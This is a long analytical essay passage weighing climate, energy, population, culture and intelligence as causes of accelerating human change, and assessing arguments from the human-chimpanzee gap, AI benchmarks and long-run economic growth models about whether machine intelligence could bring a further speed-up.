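The surge began soon after the last ice age, and the change in climate may help explain it. In 2001, Richerson, Boyd and the archaeologist Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that nobody could have lived by farming in the ice age. The air was dry and held about 30 per cent less carbon dioxide, which plants need. The climate also swung so sharply that a crop suited to one generation might fail the next. About 11,700 years ago the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier. Farming was then possible, and in the long run hard to avoid, because groups that got more food from their land outgrew their neighbours.

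The best evidence for a climate explanation of farming is that farming began independently in several parts of the world after the climate calmed down and, as far as anyone knows, nowhere before. Neither a new idea nor a new gene spreading from one place could explain this.

Farming also made it more useful to get better at obtaining food, because farmers who improve their methods get more wheat and sheep, while hunters who improve their weapons eventually run out of animals. But the effect on population growth took a long time to appear. Richerson and colleagues cite evidence that the first farmers of the Fertile Crescent multiplied no faster than hunter-gatherers in western North America.

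Climate can explain why the surge didn't start earlier. But like intelligence, it can't explain why change was so much faster in the last 200 years, because it has been fairly stable for more than 11,000. Our species also lived through a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and nobody is known to have farmed then. If Richerson and colleagues are right about culture, people at that time were too few, and knew too little, to take advantage of the climate.

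Energy is a better candidate for explaining the change in those last 200 years. People now use 19 trillion watts, or about 2,400 watts each, which is 24 times what a human body runs on. About four-fifths of it comes from coal, oil and gas. Before coal, people got most of their heat from wood and most of their mechanical power from muscle, and both needed land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with firewood would have taken a forest about one and a half times the size of the two countries.

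Fossil fuel accounts for much of the scale of recent change, since cement kilns, fertiliser plants and excavators run largely on it. But coal had been in the ground for about 300 million years, and ironmakers in northern China were burning a great deal of it in the eleventh century without starting an industrial revolution. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, including coal mines, which gave people more coal to burn in more engines. This feedback required people who could build steam pumps as well as coal to fuel them.

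### The reply on behalf of intelligence

A defender of premise 2 can generalise this last point by arguing that none of the rival causes has produced anything like human history in a species without human minds. The climate improved for every animal alive 11,000 years ago. Ants live in enormous numbers and in crowded, well-organised colonies, but have never built an engine. Some coal seams reach the surface where any animal could have got to them.

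The other causes were also partly due to intelligence. The population grew because people found better ways to feed themselves, and coal became valuable because people found uses for it. Culture also accumulated through people's intelligence. Jens Reimer saw a problem, thought of ships' rudders and tried one. The Polar Inuit couldn't recreate the kayak in 40 years, but somebody's ancestors had invented it. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, individual intelligence is key to cultural evolution, and a whole population applying even fairly weak intelligence over many generations can produce things more sophisticated than any single genius could.

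This strong reply shows that human intelligence was necessary. Boyd, Richerson and their co-authors don't deny this. They distinguish deliberate invention and choice from blind processes, and they give invention and choice a large role in human history.

Culture may not be simply stored intelligence, because people keep a lot of useful knowledge that may never have been anyone's insight. Boyd and colleagues report that pregnant women in Fiji share taboos against several kinds of fish that can carry toxins, but give quite different reasons for avoiding them. Polynesian voyagers with badly designed boats would have drowned more often, which would have improved the average boat even if nobody knew why the survivors' boats were better. In experiments where an adult opens a puzzle box with some unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones. Copying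 everything is a less efficient way to open the box, but a better way to learn a craft whose steps nobody can fully explain.

If faithful copying counts as part of intelligence, as it does in Mijic's broad definition, premise 2 is safe. But "more intelligence" in premise 4 then has to mean more of everything on the list, including teachers, apprentices and people to copy.

### Necessary conditions, triggers and rate-setters

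Much of the disagreement comes from using "cause" to mean three different things. A necessary condition is something without which the change would not have happened. A trigger starts the change at a particular time. A rate-setter controls how fast the change happens, so more of the rate-setter makes the change faster.

Suppose every 10 million people produce one important invention a year, and this rate stays constant because their intelligence does. About 10,000 years ago, when there were perhaps 5 million people, there would have been one important invention every two years. With a billion people in 1800, there would have been 100 a year, and with 8 billion now, there would be 800. Invention would have become 1,600 times faster entirely because there are more people.

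Intelligence is a necessary condition in this example, since even a large population would invent nothing without inventiveness. The calm climate is the trigger, because it let people farm and so let their numbers rise. The number of people sets the rate. Real history is messier, because knowledge, fuel, and the trade routes and books that connect people also affect the pace. But the example shows how premise 2 can be true in one sense and false in another. Intelligence made the change possible, but as far as anyone can tell, it did little to make the change speed up.

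It also shows why nobody can say what percentage of the change was due to intelligence. The number of inventions is inventiveness multiplied by population, so neither factor accounts for a separate share of the total, just as no separate share of a field's area is due to its length.

Greater intelligence would still make a difference in the example, because there would be twice as many inventions if everyone became twice as inventive. Inventiveness doesn't explain the change in pace because it didn't vary, and we can't learn from history what happens when something varies if it never did. The last 10,000 years therefore provide little direct evidence for or against the first half of premise 4, that more intelligence brings faster change. Comparing people with chimpanzees is one way to look for such evidence, but it has its own difficulties.

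### Many minds or better ones

If the number of connected minds set the pace of change in the past, many ordinary machine minds might matter more than one brilliant one. Kolodny and colleagues' equations seem to support this, although they describe prehistoric people. In them, doubling the population quadruples the number of major inventions, while doubling each person's chance of making one only doubles it.

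But half the benefit of numbers in that model comes from remembering, and computers can store what they learn and copy it at little cost. If nothing is ever forgotten, the number of major inventions after a time t is just

p × N × t

and the number of combinations depends on p × N as well. Doubling the number of minds then has exactly the same effect as doubling their inventiveness. A thousand machines that were each as inventive as a person would outdo one machine that was a hundred times as inventive, by a factor of ten. The practical question is which of the two is cheaper to increase. Copying a program generally costs much less than designing a better one, and Bostrom's point that each copy could start with everything its predecessors knew makes copies more valuable still.

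Adding more minds helps only if each one is good enough to begin with. If a mind like that of Vinge's dog has no chance of making a major invention, a million such minds will still make none. Some problems may likewise be out of reach for any number of ordinary people, and only a better mind would help with those.

The minds also have to differ. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which separate populations develop their own tools and then meet, which leads to new inventions because each has something the other lacks. A thousand copies of one program would start with the same knowledge and habits of thought. If they all had the same ideas at the same time, they would contribute no more than one mind, even though they would count as a thousand in the formula.

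Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations when each volunteer saw one earlier participant's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four, even though the larger groups had better planes available to copy. Volunteers in the larger groups may have had too much to keep in mind at once. The experiment was short and used a simple toy, and machines might have much more working memory.

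Adding more machines would therefore probably help less than the formula predicts, unless they worked on different things and had a good way to sort one another's results. A single superintelligence would have a different problem, because some of what people know is manual skill and workshop practice that hasn't been written down. It would start with far more written knowledge than Franklin's crew had, but the crew's extensive library didn't teach them to live like the Netsilik.

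## Whether the step from animals to humans predicts a step from humans to machines

Human intelligence seems to have barely changed in the last ten thousand years, so defenders of premise 4 look further back, to when it did change. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about 6 or 7 million years ago. Brains had already been evolving for about half a billion years, so the two species share nearly all of that evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but is made of the same kinds of cell. Yet there are now 8 billion people and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do to their forests.

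If such a small biological difference had such large effects, a further difference might too. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* calls this the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump in artificial intelligence. The inference also requires that intelligence above the human level be possible. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) sees no good argument that people are near the limit of what biology could achieve, let alone the limit of what software could.

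### Two observers who had never seen an intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) presents the inference as a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans with language, but have never come across an intelligence. The Believer predicts that brains will build on one another's work and design complex machines within centuries, about a thousand times faster than natural selection. The Sceptic would find an advantage of 50 per cent easier to accept, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and the best these new ones have made is a handaxe, which is far less impressive than a dividing cell. The Sceptic also asks how brains will make anything complicated without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, and the Believer can only answer that they will think of a way.

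The Sceptic reasons sensibly from the record but is wrong by an enormous margin. Even the Believer is far too cautious, and guesses that a billion years from now brains might be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

The Sceptic also reasons that if chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with humans, they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer suggests several possible reasons why they aren't, but isn't sure of any of them. Learning during childhood might compound, so that a slight advantage grows. A slightly better ability to abstract might open up much quicker routes to a solution. Or the chimpanzee brain might lack a single essential part, like a flying machine that can't take off because it is missing one gear. If learning compounds, a machine that learns better should pull ahead gradually, but if one part is missing, machines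 may show little visible progress until somebody supplies it.

In the comments below the dialogue, a reader, Kevin Dick, asked how this was not a surface analogy. The reply was that it is one, and that the debate would have ended if it had proved anything. Yudkowsky presumably wrote that reply, because another reader then praised the dialogue as a parable about possibility but said it had no bearing on probability, "as Eli freely admits". Yudkowsky later added that he had chosen the analogy using knowledge it doesn't contain. Its main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds absurd.

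The reader was right about probability, because Yudkowsky picked a case in which the Believer wins. Brains grew in many lineages, but only one produced a civilisation. Neanderthals, for example, had brains about as large as ours and never built a city. If Yudkowsky had set the same conversation among the first whales or elephants, whose descendants have brains several times heavier than ours, the Sceptic would have won.

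The next day, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had "a sample size of one", from a process very unlike human thought. He explained the gap between chimpanzees and people as a cascade, in which each improvement made the next one easier to reach, so natural selection didn't have to speed up. Modelling other people's minds might have helped our ancestors to model their own, which might have made language possible, which led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. He isn't confident about the order. If he is right, many improvements separate the two species, and the 95 per cent figure understates the difference.

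### What natural selection was rewarding

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential objection in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Richard Ngo calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Chimpanzees leave more descendants if they find fruit, avoid leopards and handle rivals well. They gain little from being slightly better at making technology or passing on knowledge. A simple change that would have made them much better at either could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When our ancestors began to benefit from such changes, natural selection could produce them quickly, and the result looks like a leap. Christiano thinks humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but the difference is much smaller.

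Christiano expects AI progress to be very fast by ordinary standards, but without a sudden jump, because developers aim directly at making systems useful. A firm that has only ever tried to make its bicycles lighter might double their comfort with one change to the saddle, but a firm that has worked on comfort for twenty years is unlikely to find such an easy gain. Christiano thinks AI developers resemble the second firm. On his view, there should be no machine equivalent of the chimpanzee, a system nearly human in design but nearly useless in practice, because developers would already have put most of its abilities to work.

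Ngo replies that simple changes that would have made chimpanzees better at culture probably existed, but that it is less clear that researchers will pursue every simple but powerful change to their machines. For decades, most AI researchers neglected the neural networks on which the field now depends. Even so, Ngo wrote that examining the argument had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

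In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky held that the human case shows only that progress suddenly takes off at some high enough level of ability. Christiano answered that people can measure how well machines improve AI without human help, and he expected this ability to rise steadily.

The history of technology has examples of both gradual improvement and sudden jumps. A steam engine without its piston moves nothing, which fits the idea of a missing part, but the first complete engines were feeble. Engineers spent 92 years improving on Newcomen's engine before a steam locomotive hauled a load along rails. The first atomic bomb was thousands of times as powerful as any earlier bomb. Since 2018, people have found AI systems worth paying for at many stages of their development, as Christiano expected. That is evidence against a long useless stage, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

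### Whether the human step could happen only once

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, accepts that humans made a great leap but denies that machines can repeat it. He describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. He attributes the leap to language, which connected brains to one another and let knowledge outlive the people who had it, whereas most of what an animal learns dies with it. In his view, the change to cumulative culture can happen only once, and machines trained on human writing start with the knowledge it has already produced.

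The AI researcher Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* by comparing natural selection with learning within a lifetime. Selection can adjust a species' genes only once a generation, while each animal learns throughout its life. An ape that learned something in only one second out of every thousand would learn about 630,000 things in a 20-year generation, and nearly all of them would be lost when it died. Culture let people keep some of that learning, so progress sped up abruptly. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so they can't get the same speedup by starting to keep it. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research.

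Some experimental evidence supports this account of the human leap. In 2007 a team led by Esther Herrmann gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. Adults would be a less informative comparison, since they have spent decades learning from other people. But children's reasoning keeps developing long after the age of two and a half, so the test can't show that reasoning contributed little to the leap.

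One reader objected that Cannell's case proves too much. Much of the case is that brains are already nearly as efficient as physics and engineering allow, and the reader saw no reason why that would limit the step from humans to machines but not the step from animals to humans. Cannell's claim about culture does distinguish the two steps, but only if culture was the last transition of its kind. He asserts that it was, but Yudkowsky's Sceptic would have been just as sure that there was nothing beyond genes.

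Transmission could improve again in at least one way. People pass on skills through words and imitation, which takes years and loses a great deal, as when the Polar Inuit forgot how to build kayaks. Copying a machine's software copies everything the machine has learned, including skills it couldn't describe. Nobody knows whether this would matter as much as language did, but it is a new way for knowledge to accumulate, and the ability to copy doesn't come from human text.

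Machines can also learn things that no human taught them. The program AlphaZero surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself. Cannell replies that it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and that Go is a tiny world with simple rules. The reader pointed to Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go, in which machines have also beaten people. That weakens Cannell's point about simplicity, but a computer can still run Dota 2 over and over at high speed, which it can't do with most of the problems scientists work on.

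### Whether human level is a threshold

Even if some level of intelligence is a tipping point, it may not be ours. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. He adds that people differ so much that it is really a range, and asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that humans are less special than they had supposed, and Walsh expects AI to show this again. In 2016 he thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he did not expect runaway growth in its intelligence.

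One reply is that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove, which is that we are clever enough to build a machine clever enough to start the process. But he concedes that a tipping point could exist at some other level.

A better reply is that human level matters because people now do nearly all the world's research. The situation changes when a machine can do that research as well and as cheaply as they can, wherever people fall on the spectrum of intelligence.

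This is a threshold in the economy, and it doesn't guarantee a tipping point. In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one as soon as we had evolved the ability. If so, we are just above the threshold for cumulative culture, which would explain why a small difference from chimpanzees had such large effects. But it would also mean that we have already crossed the threshold, so a machine slightly cleverer than a person would not cross it again.

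Differences between people also show what extra ability can do without a larger brain. A reader asked Cannell why software could not have even more of whatever separates Einstein from the average person. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as von Neumann. This is reasonable evidence that human brains have a limit, but it is little evidence about other designs, because all human brains are roughly the same size and design.

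### What machines would add at equal ability

A machine that could think only as well as a good researcher would still have advantages. It could work all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour week. If it also ran ten times as fast as a person and its owner could afford 10,000 copies, together they would do as much thinking as 420,000 researchers, or about a twentieth of the world's researchers.

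Copying also greatly reduces the total time needed for learning. In a 2008 post about emulations, which are detailed computer models of particular human brains, Carl Shulman pointed out that it would be very wasteful to teach each copy separately. If a new skill takes 2,000 hours to learn, a million people must spend two billion hours on it. With emulations, one copy could spend the 2,000 hours and its owner could then duplicate it. Shulman expected each better-trained version to replace its predecessors almost at once. The labour market would be brutal, but the whole workforce could acquire a skill overnight.

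Some of these gains would not reach people. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that early humans couldn't pass improvements in their brains to chimpanzees, whereas inventions spread among people by imitation, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. He asked what would stop a machine's discoveries from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky answered that even if machines traded improvements with one another, a person couldn't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. People would then be cut off from these improvements as chimpanzees were from ours, although they could still benefit from whatever the machines made or sold. Hanson still asked why one machine's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the others.

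Machines would also be easier to alter than brains, because nobody can try out a change to a living brain and restore the original if it goes wrong. Hutter expects easy modification and experimentation to be among the first differences between a virtual society and ours. But it is hard to know what to change, because a large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers and researchers understand only a little of what most of them do.

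### Faster thinking and better thinking

Most of these advantages let a machine do more thinking per second, which may not improve the quality of its thinking. Walsh, using an example from Vinge, doubts that a dog could play chess if it thought faster. Hutter distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computing resources, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world and considers what its inhabitants and people outside would notice as computing power grew.

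| What increases | From inside | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of minds and their surroundings together | Nothing seems to change, except that the outside world slows down | Everything inside speeds up until nobody can follow it |
| Speed of the minds only | There is more time to think about each observation, but less new information per thought | The minds make more intelligent decisions in the same time |
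| Speed of the surroundings only | There is more information, but less time to think about it | Decisions are better informed |
| Number of minds | Nobody becomes cleverer | The society can invent more in a year |

At first, outsiders could record events in the virtual world and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind and eventually lose track. The virtual society would have good reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concludes that neither the outsiders nor the virtual society might ever observe an intelligence explosion, even though the amount of computing had exploded.

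He doesn't think speed and intelligence are completely separate. Some programs, such as those that search for a good chess move, find better answers when they have more time. But others stop improving, and a mind that thinks much faster than events happen around it runs short of evidence. To a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would seem to take more than three months.

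Intelligence may also have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a player who never makes a mistake can't get better results by being more intelligent. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although nobody has enough computing power to find it. Hutter uses a general measure that scores any agent between 0 and 1 on how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest score. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of this scale, though he can't rule it out.

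Whether growth counts as explosive can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises from 0.998 to 0.999. That is a tiny improvement. On the equally consistent scale

1 / (1 − I)

the same program has gone from 500 to 1,000. Walsh makes a related complaint, that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm instead. Nor would a small improvement necessarily have small effects, since Hutter notes that a fraction of a second can decide who wins a race.

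Premise 4 avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns change in civilisation, which people can observe without measuring intelligence. If machines did a century's worth of useful research in a year, the change would be real for everyone else, whether the machines were brilliant or merely fast. A large number of fast machines could be enough to produce such change where the work is mainly thinking.

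### Machines that are ahead and behind at once

Machines have not developed by first reaching the human level and then passing it, as the comparison with chimpanzees suggests they would. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score 14 months earlier, on an uncorrected version of the problems, was about 5 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters.

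AI agents have done worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The paper covers only two case studies, and newer models have come out since.

The same machine can also score well below people or level with them on a single test, depending on the software used with it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The foundation treats the lower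 figure as the fair comparison between models. But a company would use whichever set-up works best, so the higher figure may be a better guide to the model's effects.

A machine with such uneven skills will match people at nearly all mental work only when its weakest skills catch up. By then it may be far ahead on many others, so there may never be a period when machines and people are roughly equal. Large effects could therefore come before machines reach full human level. For example, a machine might transform mathematics while still being unable to run a small office.

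The forecast date of the threshold depends heavily on how it is defined. In July 2026, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about machines that beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert expected them in 2050, assuming they arrive before 2100. Disagreement between forecasters also accounts for some of the spread.

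One of Cannell's readers proposed the narrower test of whether a machine can match the technical staff of the leading AI companies. The reader argued that this is the only human equivalence that matters, because those people build the next machine. It is a more useful threshold for premise 4 than matching humans at nearly all mental work, and companies could at least check it against their own staff. But the staff's work also consists of many tasks, from fixing bugs to deciding which experiments are worth running, and machines may take over some of them years before others.

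## What the history of economic growth suggests about another speed-up

A few economists have studied how often the world economy's growth rate has changed, and by how much, whereas people who forecast machine intelligence usually start from what machines can do. If growth has sped up before, it may do so again, and the earlier increases may give a rough idea of the size of the next one. These economists measure the economy by gross world product, the value of all the goods and services that people produce in a year.

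### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who asked Yudkowsky why machines' discoveries wouldn't spread, made the best-known attempt. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides the last two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson fitted curves to the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, after replacing the oldest population figures with newer estimates. His preferred model has three modes.

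| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The first ratio compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, because the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

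To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will be faster than industry by one of the same ratios. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a simpler model that sums four exponentials. It fits almost as well as the one he preferred, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 per cent. But in the simpler model industry doubles every 15 years, and an extra mode that doubles every 58 years comes between farming and industry. The next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. In a mailing-list message from June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years,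 while the abstract of a later version of his paper refers to days.

In 2008 Hanson retold the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says the economy doubles every 15 years and puts the two earlier speed-ups in growth at about 250-fold and 60-fold. He concludes that the economy could soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a longer time, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). He may have used the older doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks.

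The date of the next jump is even less certain than its size. Hanson supposes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. His preferred model then puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and in 2072 if it lasts as many as brain growth did. When he tested the model on data ending in 1900, it gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but moved the date when industry became dominant from 2020 to 2060.

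Growth since 2000 provides a further test of Hanson's preferred model, in which farming and industry contribute equally in 2020. Growth should by then have been halfway between their rates, doubling world product about every 12 or 13 years. According to later estimates by the economist David Roodman, world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The comparison is slightly unfair, because De Long raised his modern figures to allow for better goods and Roodman didn't, but that adjustment is too small to close the gap.

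Two past transitions, or three if brains are counted, are also a tiny sample. They show that a jump of more than a hundredfold is possible, but not that another jump will happen or that it would be that large.

### More people and more ideas

Kremer, who compared the regions that rising seas had separated, explains the acceleration without distinct modes. In his model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

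growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is the population and g is the inventiveness of each person. As in his comparison of the regions, better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones, so the growth rate of population is

g × p / (1 − α)

where 1 − α is land's share of output. If the share is one-third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Those people have more ideas, which support more people again.

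The equation implies that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Kremer's table of world population shows how well this fits.

| Starting year | People (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between the first row and 1960, the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, which is roughly what the equation predicts. The steps in between are much less regular. In the first two centuries AD, for example, the population grew less than half as fast as it had after 1000 BC, although it was more than three times as large.

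Kremer's model keeps inventiveness per person, g, constant, so it can reproduce the long acceleration without anybody becoming more intelligent. But population may not be the whole explanation. In *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, Charles Jones attributes more of the rise in new ideas to property rights, which let inventors profit from their work, than to population.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

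Growth at a constant percentage rate never reaches infinity, but growth whose rate rises with size does. Suppose the growth rate is k × p, as in Kremer's model. The number of people added each year is then

dp/dt = k × p²

To see where this leads, consider 1/p, which gets smaller as the population gets larger:

d(1/p)/dt = −(1/p²) × dp/dt = −k

So 1/p falls by the same amount every year. It must reach zero at a definite time, when p becomes infinite. The time left is 1 / (k × p), or one divided by the current growth rate. The world's population was growing at 2 per cent a year in 1960, which gives 1 / 0.02 = 50 years, so the population would have become infinite in 2010. The first doubling would have taken 25 years, the next 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

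In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a more careful calculation of this kind and, apparently as a joke, chose Friday 13 November 2026 as the day the population would become infinite.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to world product since 10,000 BC. He let the growth rate rise with the size of the economy raised to a power, B, and added random shocks so that history could have gone differently. In some of his simulated histories, the economy takes off thousands of years earlier than in others. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Growth like this still reaches infinity in a finite time, and in Roodman's model the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

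Roodman had hoped that the random shocks would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Instead, starting from the economy of 2019, the model put the chance of avoiding it at about 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes that the model is right, and the predicted date of infinite output depends on the data. Other versions gave 2041 and 2060, and a fit to population alone gave 2175. With data that stopped in 2000, the model gave 2031, or 2022 with De Long's estimates. When Roodman included rough figures going back a million years, the model implied a 98 per cent chance that civilisation would never have taken off.

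In the plain-language account *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman treats his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in the model shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or crash.

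Roodman also found that steady growth is harder to derive from standard economic theory than acceleration. The usual models assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If a richer society can instead pay for more research, growth normally accelerates. For example, he imagines an economy that doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles its output. If it doubles its technology too, output rises fourfold. It now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it can triple everything, and output rises ninefold.

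### How much anyone knows about ancient output

Roodman's first figure for world product, 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC, comes from multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by an assumed bare-subsistence income of 400 dollars per person. The other ancient figures also rest mainly on guesses about population.

Those guesses have few independent sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his estimates before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, De Long used Kremer's figures, and Hanson used De Long's. Roodman also took his population figures from the atlas, so the three models can't confirm one another. De Long warns, in a paper on Equitable Growth's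 website, that estimates can agree without being correct.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined these data and several archaeological datasets. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. He found very little support for the claim that growth had been accelerating steadily since farming began. The best archaeological evidence was slightly against it, and a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

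Roodman's date moved by only a few years when he tested it against such errors. When he multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7 and later ones by less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2043. When he divided by the same amounts, it moved to 2050. But in each test he changed all the figures in the same direction. Errors that made one century look too rich and the next too poor could do more to hide a real acceleration or create a false one.

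### One long acceleration or a few jumps

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay defended the continuous view. The commenter accepted that estimates of the population in AD 1 are so uncertain that they are almost no help in judging whether growth sped up between then and 1500. But the commenter argued that the record since 1500 is much better and shows growth accelerating, which a model with only three fixed growth rates fits badly. That model has more adjustable numbers than the continuous one, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

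Roodman's model also predicts the same period poorly. He tested it by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the 95th percentile of its predictions, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break with the earlier trend. Growth since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts. Its smooth curve for 2047 implies growth of more than 6 per cent a year in 2019, but the average since 2000 was about 3.7 per cent.

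Research on productivity supports a version of the view that growth comes in jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If productivity rises by 2 each year, it grows by 2% when it starts at 100 but by only 1% when it has reached 200. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. On this account, growth rates fall between jumps, and the pattern can't be used to predict when the next jump will come.

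The two views may be closer than they look, because steady growth in one part of the economy could produce a jump in total growth. The reader who defended continuous growth pointed out that a small part of the economy can grow quickly for years before anyone sees it in the total. If an automated sector doubled every year or two, it might add 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and 10 points a year or two later.

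### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil measures acceleration by the time between important events instead of by output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer, showing how long ago each happened and how long the next took to follow. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line that leads to very short gaps in the present. He used 15 lists of milestones by different authors to show that the pattern didn't depend on his own choices.

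The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the lists, became one of his critics. The main objection is that whoever chooses the milestones can create the curve. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then a tenth of the one before, whatever the events were. People know and care more about the recent past, so all 15 lists could contain the same mistake. Someone in the year 1000 could have drawn a similar curve that ended in 1000.

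A much shorter list shows how adding one event can break the pattern. Roodman reports that in 1947 the French writer François Meyer chose four upswings in human history, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 per cent of the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the upswings would converge around 2190. But adding the printing press, in about 1450, splits the last gap into 350 and 300 years, so the gaps no longer shrink at a steady rate.

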